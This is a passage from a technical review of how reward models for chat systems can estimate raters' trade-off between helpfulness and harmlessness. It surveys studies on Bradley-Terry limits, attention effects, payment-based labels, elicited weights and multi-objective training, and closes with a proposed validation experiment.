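| 0.5 | 15 | 0.067 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | −10 | 0.1 | 2 |

Xing's proof applies the same arithmetic to every pair. For any set of values and any levels of attention, the analyst can choose defaults that account for the remaining choices. If the analyst rules out defaults, adjusting attention can still fit the data as long as the better response in each pair is also the more popular one. So any w that predicts the majority choice in every pair fits the data perfectly. The error rates then don't narrow the range of w any further, and the analyst knows only which two thresholds it lies between.

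This result depends on letting attention vary freely. If attention were the same for every pair and there were no defaults, the formula would reduce to the Bradley-Terry model, and attention would cancel from w just as the noise scale does. An analyst could also assume that attention depends on something measurable, such as length, but couldn't confirm that assumption from the choices alone.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B and B is better than C. At one setting, people pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their average share of wins, so it puts B (64%) above A (60%). This could happen if B and C were worded alike, which made C's weakness easy to see, while A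 was written so differently that its advantage over either was hard to see.

Raters could also pay more attention to some attributes than to others, which would directly bias the estimate of w. If a rater with a w of 2 noticed only half of the differences in harmlessness, their labels would imply a w of about 1 when the differences are small. The developer would then underestimate how much the rater cares about harm.

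### Choices that no single score can fit

Xing also looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. If a Bradley-Terry model is correct, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons add up to zero, because each language model's score is added once and subtracted once. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was around loops, so no set of scores could reproduce it. In votes simulated from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model, this share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in only one simulation in twenty.

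The excess is statistically clear but small, and it became weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. It also doesn't have to come from attention, as Xing acknowledges, because the votes combine many people and prompts. Differences in w can produce the same pattern. Take the three responses from the earlier example of a cycle: A with h = 80 and s = 40, B with h = 70 and s = 50, and C with h = 60 and s = 60. If half the raters have a w of 0.5, half have a w of 3, and all of them follow the Bradley-Terry model with a σ of 5, their pooled choices are:

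- A over B, 37%
- B over C, 37%
- A over C, 44%

Scores that fit the first two figures predict 26% for the third. Yet every rater has a fixed weight, and the majority choices don't form a cycle.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows why a more capable reward model can't remove this misfit. A reward model turns each response into a list of features and then computes a score from them, so two responses with the same features get the same score. Dong and colleagues compare the model's prediction error with the lowest error possible for someone who knew the exact choice probabilities, and divide the excess into two parts. One is the loss from treating different responses as identical. The other, the agreement cost, is the loss from forcing the remaining distinctions into a single score.

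The division uses the average choice probability within each group of pairs that the model can't distinguish. The first part is the gap between the true probabilities and these averages, and the second is the gap between the averages and the probabilities that the scores imply. The two parts add up exactly, without overlap, because the score can't vary within a group.

In one example with three responses, raters pick the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each two times in three. If the features can't distinguish the first response from the third, the model has to predict 50% for that pair, even though raters split two to one. If the features distinguish all three, the model still can't fit the cycle, so it does best by giving them equal scores and predicting 50% for every pair. The total loss is the same in both cases, but in the second case all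 of it is agreement cost.

In simulations and in data on jokes and sushi, the first part fell and the agreement cost rose as Dong and colleagues added features. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Adding features can't raise the lowest achievable total, because a model can leave them unused, so the increases probably come from how the researchers fitted or restricted the scores. The rise in agreement cost is more relevant to w. If a model can't detect subtle harm, any disagreement about how much that harm matters stays hidden. With a better model the disagreement becomes visible, but it isn't resolved.

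### Trade-offs between prompts

Even if labels did identify w, that would not be enough for training, because a chat system has limited capacity to change, and improving its answer to one prompt may worsen its answer to another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) reports a training run in which 27% of tracked prompts ended with a higher training loss than they started with.

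Suppose the value of a response is k(h + w·s), where k is the importance of the prompt. A question about a medicine's dose might have a k of 100, and a request for a limerick a k of 1. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, so k multiplies both values and cancels. Their choices can therefore reveal w but not k.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best system from such choices. They imagine two chat systems that differ on only two prompts, with each system better on one. Two developers agree about which response to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different systems. Their labels are identical, so any method that uses only the labels gives both developers the same system, which is wrong for one of them. The proof puts almost no limits on the developer's preferences across prompts. If every prompt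 had the same k, the labels could still be enough.

The Bradley-Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how often people choose each side. But nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake or without dangerous medical advice, so the model gives the two improvements about equally large estimates. Most datasets also have only one label per pair, which doesn't show how often people would choose each side.

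Whitfill and Slocum address this by asking raters how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. The reward model then learns scores whose differences match these amounts. Five raters gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, which took them roughly 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better response.

Payments could also fill the gap in coverage, because they make pairs informative even when nothing is traded off. If a rater would pay $1 for 10 more points of helpfulness and $2 for 10 more points of harmlessness, w is 2, even if neither improvement lowers the other attribute. This works only if payments rise in proportion to the improvement. In Baron's experiment, the amounts people would pay to save time rose more slowly than that. If raters behaved the same way, they would pay about $2.90 for 20 points of harmlessness instead of $4, and comparing that with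 $1 for 10 points of helpfulness would give a w of 1.45.

Whitfill and Slocum compared training on payments with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat system on choices without a separate reward model. They ran a small test with systems that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could judge whole systems. Training on payments selected the preferred system 90% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO. In a simulation, training on payments earned about 50% more reward than DPO, although the simulated raters reported the strength of each preference without error.

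The results with real raters and full training were mixed. Both methods produced systems that favoured the preferred response about equally often (52% and 51%). When comparisons were weighted by payment, the figures were 57% for training on payments and 53% for DPO. Training on payments did better where Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified the difference between responses as substantive, and worse where it was stylistic. Its win rate against GPT-4 on a standard benchmark rose from 3.8% to 5.9%, a large relative gain from a very low base. These results suggest that payments contain useful information about importance. But the raters never paid anything, and the researchers rescaled each rater's amounts to a common spread, which removes any difference between raters in how much they care overall.

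### Strength of preference from existing records

Developers may already have clues to the strength of a preference, such as how long the rater took or how many other raters agreed. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses these clues only to rank the comparisons within a group, such as those by one rater, from strongest to weakest preference. It then trains the reward model so that the gaps between the scores of the two responses in each comparison tend to follow the same order. A fixed score of zero at the bottom of the list trains the model to score the preferred response higher. If a group contains only one comparison, the method is the same as Bradley-Terry training.

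Response time looked promising in a simpler task. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, so response time added information.

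Response time did not help when Kaufmann and colleagues tested their method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared answers from language models, with four labels for each pair. This may be because the raters also had to rate attributes and explain their choices before finishing. Asking raters whether a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points over Bradley-Terry training, a difference that could be due to chance. Agreement among the four raters worked best, raising accuracy by 3 points and matching the Bradley-Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs.

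However, agreement is a risky measure of strength when raters have different weights. The two groups in the pooling example split evenly at every threshold between 0.5 and 3, so their agreement is as low as possible. Yet at a threshold of 1.75 and a harmlessness difference of 10 points, each rater sees a 12.5-point difference in value, and the two groups prefer opposite responses. Ranking by agreement would treat this as near-indifference. The method may therefore improve overall accuracy by discounting the comparisons that show how raters' weights differ.

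### Fixed quality thresholds

Some reward models represent disagreement explicitly by outputting two numbers for each response, an average value and a spread across raters. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that pairwise choices can't determine the scale of these numbers. If every average and every spread doubles, the differences between averages and the noise both double, so all the choice probabilities stay the same.

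They add two fixed standards and ask whether each response meets them. Suppose the standards are "acceptable", at a value of 40, and "good", at 60, and that raters' values for a response follow a normal distribution:

| Response | Rated at least acceptable | Rated good | Average value | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 84% | 50% | 60 | 20 |
| Second | 69% | 50% | 60 | 40 |

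Half the raters put each response above 60, so both averages are 60. For the first response, 84% of raters are above 40. In a normal distribution, this means 40 is one standard deviation below the average, so the standard deviation is 20. For the second, 69% are above 40, which puts 40 half a standard deviation below the average, so the standard deviation is 40. The proof works because each response's two percentages give two equations, which determine the two unknowns, the average and the standard deviation.

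The standards also show whether raters consider either response good enough, which choices between two responses cannot show. The spread shows that raters disagree but not why, because different weights, different standards and carelessness would all widen it.

Fang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on four datasets with frequent disagreement, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. But existing datasets rarely include labels for whether a response meets a fixed standard, so they generated these labels from the scores of another reward model or a language-model judge. The judge's score is a weighted sum of its ratings of several qualities, which builds a set of trade-off weights into the training data before any rater's weight has been estimated. The identification result would apply to raters' values only if the raters supplied the labels.

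### Regressing overall preferences on attribute ratings

Some datasets record more than an overall choice. MultiPref's raters also said which response in each pair was more helpful, more truthful and more harmless. An analyst can run a logistic regression of the overall choices on these judgements and divide the coefficient on harmlessness by the coefficient on helpfulness. The regression is useful for predicting choices in similar data, but there are several reasons not to read the ratio as w.

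The most basic limitation is that the judgements record which response won on an attribute, but not by how much. Suppose a rater would give up two points of helpfulness for one point of harmlessness, so w is 2. If the more helpful response typically wins by 30 points and the more harmless one by 5, a typical win on helpfulness is worth 30 points of helpfulness and a typical win on harmlessness is worth 10. The regression would give a ratio of about one-third instead of 2, which makes helpfulness look three times as important as harmlessness. Ratings from 1 to 5 contain more information, but the ratio then depends on how many points of each attribute a step covers.

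Attributes also tend to occur together. If the more truthful response were also the more helpful one in every pair, any split of the weight between the two attributes would fit equally well. When they coincide in most pairs, the few exceptions determine both coefficients, so a handful of unusual labels can change the ratio a lot. Raters who already prefer a response may also rate it higher on every attribute, in which case the coefficients partly measure how the overall preference affects the ratings.

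Attributes that nobody rated cause a different error. Suppose a rater's value for a response is h + 2s + 0.1 × (number of words), and that, at a given level of helpfulness, each extra point of harmlessness comes with ten fewer words. Those ten words are worth one point, so a regression that leaves out length would put w at about 1 instead of 2. That estimate would predict choices well as long as safer answers were shorter. If the developer then trained the chat system to write safe answers at full length, predicting choices would require a weight of 2. Adding more attributes to the regression reduces this error, but analysts can include only attributes they have thought of and can score.

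Comparing the coefficients with what raters say matters to them wouldn't settle the question, because the two could agree closely while both differed from w. The apartment experiment by Pajala and colleagues suggests that such statements may reflect an attribute's impact more than its weight, and regression coefficients on standardised ratings measure something similar.

An analyst could make the regression more informative by scoring both responses on fixed scales, including length and other likely influences, and fitting each rater separately. The estimate of a rater's weight would still be reliable only if that rater had labelled enough pairs in which one response was more helpful, the other was less harmful, and the rater would value the two about equally. Few raters in an ordinary dataset are likely to have done so, because nobody chose the pairs for that purpose.

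## Building elicited weights into a reward model

Since ordinary labels seldom settle w, a developer can measure it separately and build it into the reward model. This design has a scoring stage and a weighing stage, and takes four steps:

1. Train a scorer that gives each response separate numbers for helpfulness (h) and harmlessness (s).
2. Choose comparisons whose thresholds cover the plausible range of w, put them to raters and estimate w from the answers.
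3. Score each response as h + w·s, and train the chat system on that score.
4. Check whether the score predicts choices between real responses that played no part in the earlier steps.

The second step works only if raters have a reasonably stable w and their choices reveal it despite errors. If the comparisons use labelled points instead of written responses, the attributes must also be the ones that matter in real responses. The third step requires the scorer's points to have the same meaning as the rater's. The last step tests these assumptions together, so a bad result doesn't show which one is false.

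With this design, a developer can read w, publish it, and change it without collecting new labels. The equivalent weight in a standard reward model is much harder to find and change.

### Whether the scorer and the rater use the same points

Suppose a rater has a w of 1.3, and the scorer compresses harmlessness, assigning a 5-point difference where the rater sees 10. To the rater, one response is 10 points more helpful and the other is 10 points more harmless. The rater prefers the more harmless response by 13 − 10 = 3 points, but the reward model scores the more helpful one higher by 10 − 1.3 × 5 = 3.5 points. Training on these scores therefore teaches the chat system to make the wrong choice, even though the developer measured w correctly.

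The developer could instead estimate w in the scorer's units by asking raters to compare real responses and fitting their choices to the scorer's numbers. In this example the estimate would be 2.6, which gives the right answer. This correction works if the two scales differ by a constant factor, but not if the scorer measures something else, like the harmlessness model that favoured refusing a question about yogurt.

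Random error in the scores also distorts the estimate. If half the variation in the harmlessness score differences is error, and the helpfulness scores are accurate, a regression will recover only about half the true weight on harmlessness. The lower weight may predict choices well because it reduces the influence of an unreliable score, but it is not the rater's w.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how well one person's scores can replace another's, using MultiPref, in which four raters judged each pair. It examined cases where the attribute scores involved no trade-off, because one response was better on at least one attribute and worse on none. Raters' own scores favored the response they had rejected overall in only 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%). The average scores of the other three raters did so in 780 cases (28.8%). A single other rater's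 scores gave a similar result, so averaging wasn't the cause.

No choice of w could correct these errors, because any set of positive weights favours a response that is at least as good on every attribute. The 0.6% is probably too low, since people who judge the attributes and the whole response together may adjust one judgement to match the other. But a scorer trained on many people's ratings is likely to produce ratings closer to those of the other three raters than to those of the rater whose w the developer measured.

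Language models used as scorers had a related problem. Pan and colleagues selected 23 pairs in which all four raters saw the same conflict between attributes, and showed each pair to several models in both orders. In 16 of its 45 valid answers, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol gave attribute scores that showed no conflict, so it picked a winner. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B did the same in 35 of 46. Both models applied the decision rule correctly to their own scores. An elicited weight would not have affected the answers without a conflict, even though all four raters had seen a trade-off.

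### Eliciting weights from a few comparisons

Pan and colleagues also ran the closest test of the second and fourth steps, using raters' own attribute scores instead of a learned scorer. They kept every combination of weights that agreed with the rater's earlier choices, rather than estimating one weight for each attribute. They predicted a new choice only when all remaining combinations gave the same answer.

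With two attributes, the method finds an interval for w. For example, if a rater's earlier choices put w between 1 and 2, the method predicts the choice for any pair with a threshold below 1 or above 2, and makes no prediction for pairs with thresholds in between.

The researchers used up to four earlier choices from each of 80 raters to try to predict 4,847 later judgements by the same raters. The earlier choices all came from pairs in which the attributes conflicted. If no weights fitted all of a rater's earlier choices, the method discarded those choices and predicted only the pairs without a trade-off.

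Those pairs alone covered 3,369 of the later judgements (69.5%), with an error rate of 0.7% where the rater had an overall preference. The elicited weights added 110 predictions and raised coverage to 71.8%. The error rate on the additions was much higher, at 15%. The researchers repeated the test with other limits on the number of earlier choices:

| Most choices per rater | Choices used | Raters whose choices conflicted | Added predictions | Errors, where the rater had a preference |
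|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 0 | 62 | 5 of 61 (8%) |
| 2 | 117 | 1 | 92 | 12 of 89 (13%) |
| 4 | 180 | 2 | 110 | 16 of 106 (15%) |
| 8 | 225 | 4 | 98 | 16 of 95 (17%) |

With up to four choices per rater, the method left 1,368 judgements (28%) undecided, but in 1,228 of these the rater had no overall preference either. A fairer test is the 246 cases in which the rater preferred one response and the attributes alone did not determine which. The elicited weights decided 106 of these and matched the rater's preference in 90, compared with about 53 expected by chance. A few choices per rater therefore gave useful information about raters' weights, but not enough to decide most conflicts.

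Allowing eight choices instead of four reduced the number of predictions. Consistent extra choices can only narrow the range of possible weights, which never reduces the number of pairs the method can predict. The loss must therefore have come from raters whose later choices contradicted their earlier ones, which made the method discard all their data. As in the halving procedure, one mistaken answer can do lasting damage. Finding the weights that agree with the most choices, or fitting a model of error, would have kept these raters' data.

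The results also confirm that ordinary labels rarely contain the comparisons an analyst needs. The 80 raters had given an average of 92 earlier labels each, but the researchers obtained fewer than three conflicts per rater, although the limit was eight.

### Declaring a range of weights

If nobody has elicited weights, a developer can declare a range of weights that seems reasonable. Pan and colleagues tried this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared language models on task performance, communication style, quality of interaction, and trust and safety, and then named an overall winner. Their range allowed each criterion 20% to 40% of the total weight, so none could count more than twice as much as another.

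If one model wins on three criteria and loses on the fourth, its advantage is at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for any weights in the range, so it wins under the rule. If it wins on two, loses on one and ties on the last, its advantage could be 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so the rule doesn't determine a winner.

Using the declared range raised the share of the 30,425 comparisons that the rule could decide from 78.0% to 80.5%. Where people had an overall preference, the 756 additional verdicts differed from it 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for verdicts that needed no trade-off. The rule left 5,937 comparisons undecided. People had an overall preference in most of these (3,683), unlike in MultiPref, so a range broad enough to avoid controversy left many real preferences unexplained.

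The researchers also tested a range that let the trust and safety criterion have up to 55% of the weight. A model that won on the other three criteria could then lose to one that won on safety, because its advantage could be as low as 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1. Comparing the error counts under the two ranges shows how often people sided with one criterion against the other three. They did so in 14 of 225 cases (6%) when the one was safety, and in 14 of 498 (3%) when it was another criterion. These counts are small, but they suggest that treating the four criteria alike slightly understates how much people care about safety.

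A developer who leaves the weighting to a language model may end up with equal weights. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol 200 artificial pairs of responses with conflicting criteria, each in both orders, and no rule for resolving the conflicts. It named a winner in 176 of 400 answers, and in 119 of these it stated no reason for putting one criterion before another. Whenever it named a winner and one response led on more criteria, it chose that response, which is equivalent to weighting the criteria equally.

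### Choosing informative comparisons

Well before the recent work on chat systems, researchers elicited similar weights for software that sorts cases into two classes. A program that detects heart attacks can miss one or raise a false alarm, and lowering one error rate usually raises the other. In metric elicitation, which Gaurush Hiranandani and colleagues developed, an expert compares programs with different mixes of errors, and each answer determines the next comparison. The answers show how many false alarms the expert would accept to avoid one missed heart attack.

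Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, warn that people may find such comparisons hard to judge in the abstract, and propose inferring the ratio from decisions people already make. Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose chance of having a heart attack is at least 10%. At exactly 10%, the doctor must be indifferent between treating and not treating, and so must consider missing a heart attack nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly. If tests always made the diagnosis certain, every doctor would make the same decisions whatever their ratio, so it couldn't be inferred.

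Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions needed depends on how often they fall near the doctor's threshold. For a doctor who never errs, doubling the precision takes about twice as many decisions. They also show that an analyst can sometimes recover the ratio from a doctor who ignores part of the evidence, even without knowing which part.

Comparing groups of examples can also get more from each answer. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot to find objects in houses while balancing five objectives, including speed, exploration and safety. The weights on these objectives were an input to the robot's control system, so users could change them without retraining it. To infer a user's weights, they showed the user two groups of runs, each group produced with a different set of weights, and asked which group the user preferred. They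 used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have identical proportions, to compare the inferred weights with weights set by experts.

| Method | Comparisons | Runs shown | Similarity to experts' weights | People chose the run made for the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single runs | 50 | 100 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Single runs | 500 | 1,000 | 0.90 | not reported |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.94 | 65% |
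| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.86 | 59% |

Ten comparisons of larger groups of runs worked almost as well as 500 comparisons of single runs. Grouping also helped when people watched the same number of runs either way, probably because a robot's behaviour in any one house depends partly on luck. A developer could similarly show raters several responses written under each of two weights.

However, cosine similarity can be high even when the errors are large. With two objectives, weights in the proportions 1 to 1 and 1 to 2 have a similarity of 0.95, although w differs by a factor of two. The last column of the table reports a more demanding test. People read a scenario, such as searching quietly at night, and picked the more suitable of two runs. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best result was modest. The method also assumes that each user's preferences are fixed and linear.

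### Comparing imagined outcomes

Elicitation doesn't require real examples at all. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, learn weights from outcomes that software has made up. For a policy on pandemic lockdowns, their method works as follows:

1. Two language models, one acting as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, agree on a few measurable features, such as the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the rules.
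2. Software invents outcomes by drawing random values for the features. It then picks the pair on which the weights that are still plausible disagree most, and lets at most two features differ.
3. A labeller says which outcome is better, and the software updates the weights.
4. After many rounds, the weighted sum of the features becomes the reward.

Each question resembles one row of an anchored menu.

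The researchers tested the method only on simulated lockdowns, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two known reward functions for each. They measured the correlation between how the learned and known rewards ranked 500 simulated runs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. After 2,000 noisy labels generated from the known reward, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.94 for lockdowns and 0.74 and 0.71 for insulin. But the researchers had fitted the simulated labeller to the same 500 runs, so these results mainly show that the method can recover weights that fit those runs.

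In other tests, Google's Gemini 3 labelled the pairs after reading a description of the objectives. On one insulin objective, the resulting reward had a correlation of 0.85 with the known reward, compared with 0.27 when Gemini wrote a reward function directly from the same description. On one traffic objective, direct writing did better, with a correlation of 0.27 compared with near zero for the labelled pairs. Labelling specific pairs can therefore reveal weights that a general description doesn't specify, but it doesn't always.

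No person labelled any of the pairs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave human labelling to future work, and ask whether people could make sense of imagined outcomes that may be physically impossible. Raters might have the same difficulty with a response labelled as both almost perfectly helpful and extremely harmful. Few people would answer 2,000 questions, so a developer would have to use fewer features or pool many raters' answers.

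### Accepting "incomparable" as an answer

All the methods so far require an exact trade-off from raters who may not have one. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) allows four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable. Its model learns a separate value for each objective instead of a single reward.

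Write a and b for the first option's advantage on two objectives, with negative numbers for a disadvantage. The model gives each answer a score:

- first is better: (a + b)/2
- second is better: −(a + b)/2
- equally good: α
- incomparable: γ·|a − b|/√2 + β

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four. The constants α and β set how readily the rater gives the last two answers, and γ sets how sensitive the rater is to conflict. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1, the probabilities are:

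| Advantages (a, b) | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 51% | 1% | 19% | 29% |
| 0, 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 2, −2 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
| −2, 2 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |

The last three rows have a total advantage of zero, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat them alike. The extra answers distinguish a pair with nothing at stake from a pair with a serious conflict.

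They also make training harder. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model with linear scores is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck at a false minimum. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats the four answers sensibly has a convex loss. In the table, for example, "incomparable" is likely at (2, −2) and (−2, 2) but unlikely halfway between them, at (0, 0). The loss for that answer is therefore higher at the midpoint than at either end, which is impossible for a convex function.

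Learning several rewards also still leaves the choice of trade-off to the developer instead of the raters. The usual goal is a set of systems, none of which is beaten on every objective by another system, and the developer then has to pick one.

### Training on the weakest criterion

*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROSPER, an algorithm for preferences that form cycles. It avoids choosing a weight in advance by keeping the criteria separate throughout training. For each prompt, a language model judges the chat system's responses against those of a reference system on every item of a checklist. The algorithm finds the item on which the chat system does worst, updates the system to do better on it, and repeats.

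Cycles don't prevent this, because PROSPER needs only the share of comparisons that a system wins. Suppose response A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. Each response loses to one of the others, but a system that gives each of the three a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any of them, counting a tie as half a win.

Splitting an overall judgement into criteria reduced the cycles in the judge's answers but did not remove them. Zhang and colleagues report that PROSPER outperformed every method they compared it with on tests of instruction following and general chat. They used models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A language model gave all the feedback, so the experiments don't show whether human raters would accept the trade-offs.

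Always improving the worst criterion is a strong position on trade-offs, and raters might not share it. In effect, the weakest criterion for each prompt gets all the weight. Suppose one system wins 70% of comparisons on helpfulness and 48% on harmlessness, and another wins 50% on each. PROSPER's objective favours the second system, which is 20 percentage points worse on helpfulness and only two points better on harmlessness. A rater with a w near 1 would probably object. The choice of checklist items also matters more than in a weighted sum, because a trivial item can determine the result if the system does badly on it.

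### Letting the weight change with the level

A developer can also keep a single reward but let w depend on how helpful and harmless a response already is. One formula is

V = √h + 1.3·√s

Here one more point of harmlessness is worth 1.3 × √(h/s) points of helpfulness:

| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Helpfulness points worth one harmlessness point |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.3 |
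| 20 | 80 | 0.65 |

An extra point of harmlessness matters most when harmlessness is low. The square root reflects this because it satisfies the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe diminishing returns. Under these conditions, the value of an extra point grows without limit as an attribute approaches zero, and shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows large. Logarithms also satisfy the conditions, but have a stronger effect. As the harmlessness score s approaches zero, log(s) falls without limit, so no possible gain in helpfulness could make up for the loss.

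The best evidence for such a formula in this context comes from the war study by Guzmán and colleagues. They fitted a curve to people's average answers, and the square-root formula implies exactly the same curve, with soldiers in place of helpfulness, civilians in place of harmlessness and 1.25 in place of 1.3. The formula would also explain the participants' compromises.

Curved formulas are more sensitive to the scorer than linear ones. Adding 20 points to every harmlessness score does not change choices under the linear formula V = h + w·s. If the formula uses square roots, the same change lowers the value of a harmlessness point at h = 80 and s = 20 from 2.6 to 1.8. The scorer's zero must match the rater's zero, but scores from a Bradley-Terry model have no meaningful zero. A developer would have to calibrate them, perhaps by asking raters which responses meet fixed standards. The analyst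 would also need menus at several levels of both attributes. Even then, a smooth curve would only approximate the choices of raters who apply a threshold.

### An experiment to test the two-stage design

None of these studies gave raters an anchored menu and then used the resulting weights in a reward model. An experiment with 100 raters could test the whole design:

1. In the first session, each rater completes four ten-row menus of labelled points in random order. The menus combine two sizes of harmlessness gain with two starting levels of harmlessness, and include a few extra rows with obvious answers. The analyst estimates each rater's w both by counting correct predictions and with a model of error.
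2. The raters then compare 60 pairs of real responses in which the scorer puts one response ahead on helpfulness and the other ahead on harmlessness. The thresholds range from well below the typical w to well above it. Raters can also answer "equally good" or "can't compare".
3. Two weeks later, the same raters repeat the menus and 20 of the pairs, and compare 30 new pairs. On another day they score the new responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, so that their choices are less likely to influence their scores.
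4. The analyst predicts the choices in the 30 new pairs, using each rater's menu weight from the first session.

The analyst should make the same predictions with w set to 1 for everyone, with the group's median weight, and with weights fitted to each rater's 60 earlier choices. The most important comparison is with a standard reward model trained on ordinary labels from the same raters. Collecting those labels should take as much of the raters' time as the menus and scoring did, because a method that needs twice the work ought to predict better.

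The new pairs would give up to 3,000 choices. If two methods disagree on 30% of them, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about one percentage point, or somewhat more because each rater makes many choices. The experiment could therefore detect a five-point difference but probably not a one-point difference.

The repeated pairs show the highest accuracy any method could reach. If raters repeated their earlier answer 73% of the time, as the students did in the experiment by Baillon and colleagues, and were equally error-prone on every pair, even a perfect model of their preferences would predict only about 84% of their choices.

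By combining the sessions and the two sets of scores, the analyst could trace a failure to its likely cause:

| Result | Premise in doubt |
|---|---|
| Menu weights change between sessions by more than random error allows | Raters have a stable w |
| Consistency scores are close to those of random answers | Choices reveal w despite errors |
| Menu weights fit the menus but not choices between real responses, even with raters' own scores | The attributes in the menus are the ones that matter in real responses |
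| Predictions succeed with raters' own scores and fail with the scorer's | The reward model can use w as elicited |

Even if the two-stage model predicted well, the developer would still need to train one chat system with it and another with the standard reward model, and ask the raters to compare their responses. Training changes the responses a system writes and may favour those the scorer overrates, so a weight that works on existing responses could fail on the new ones.
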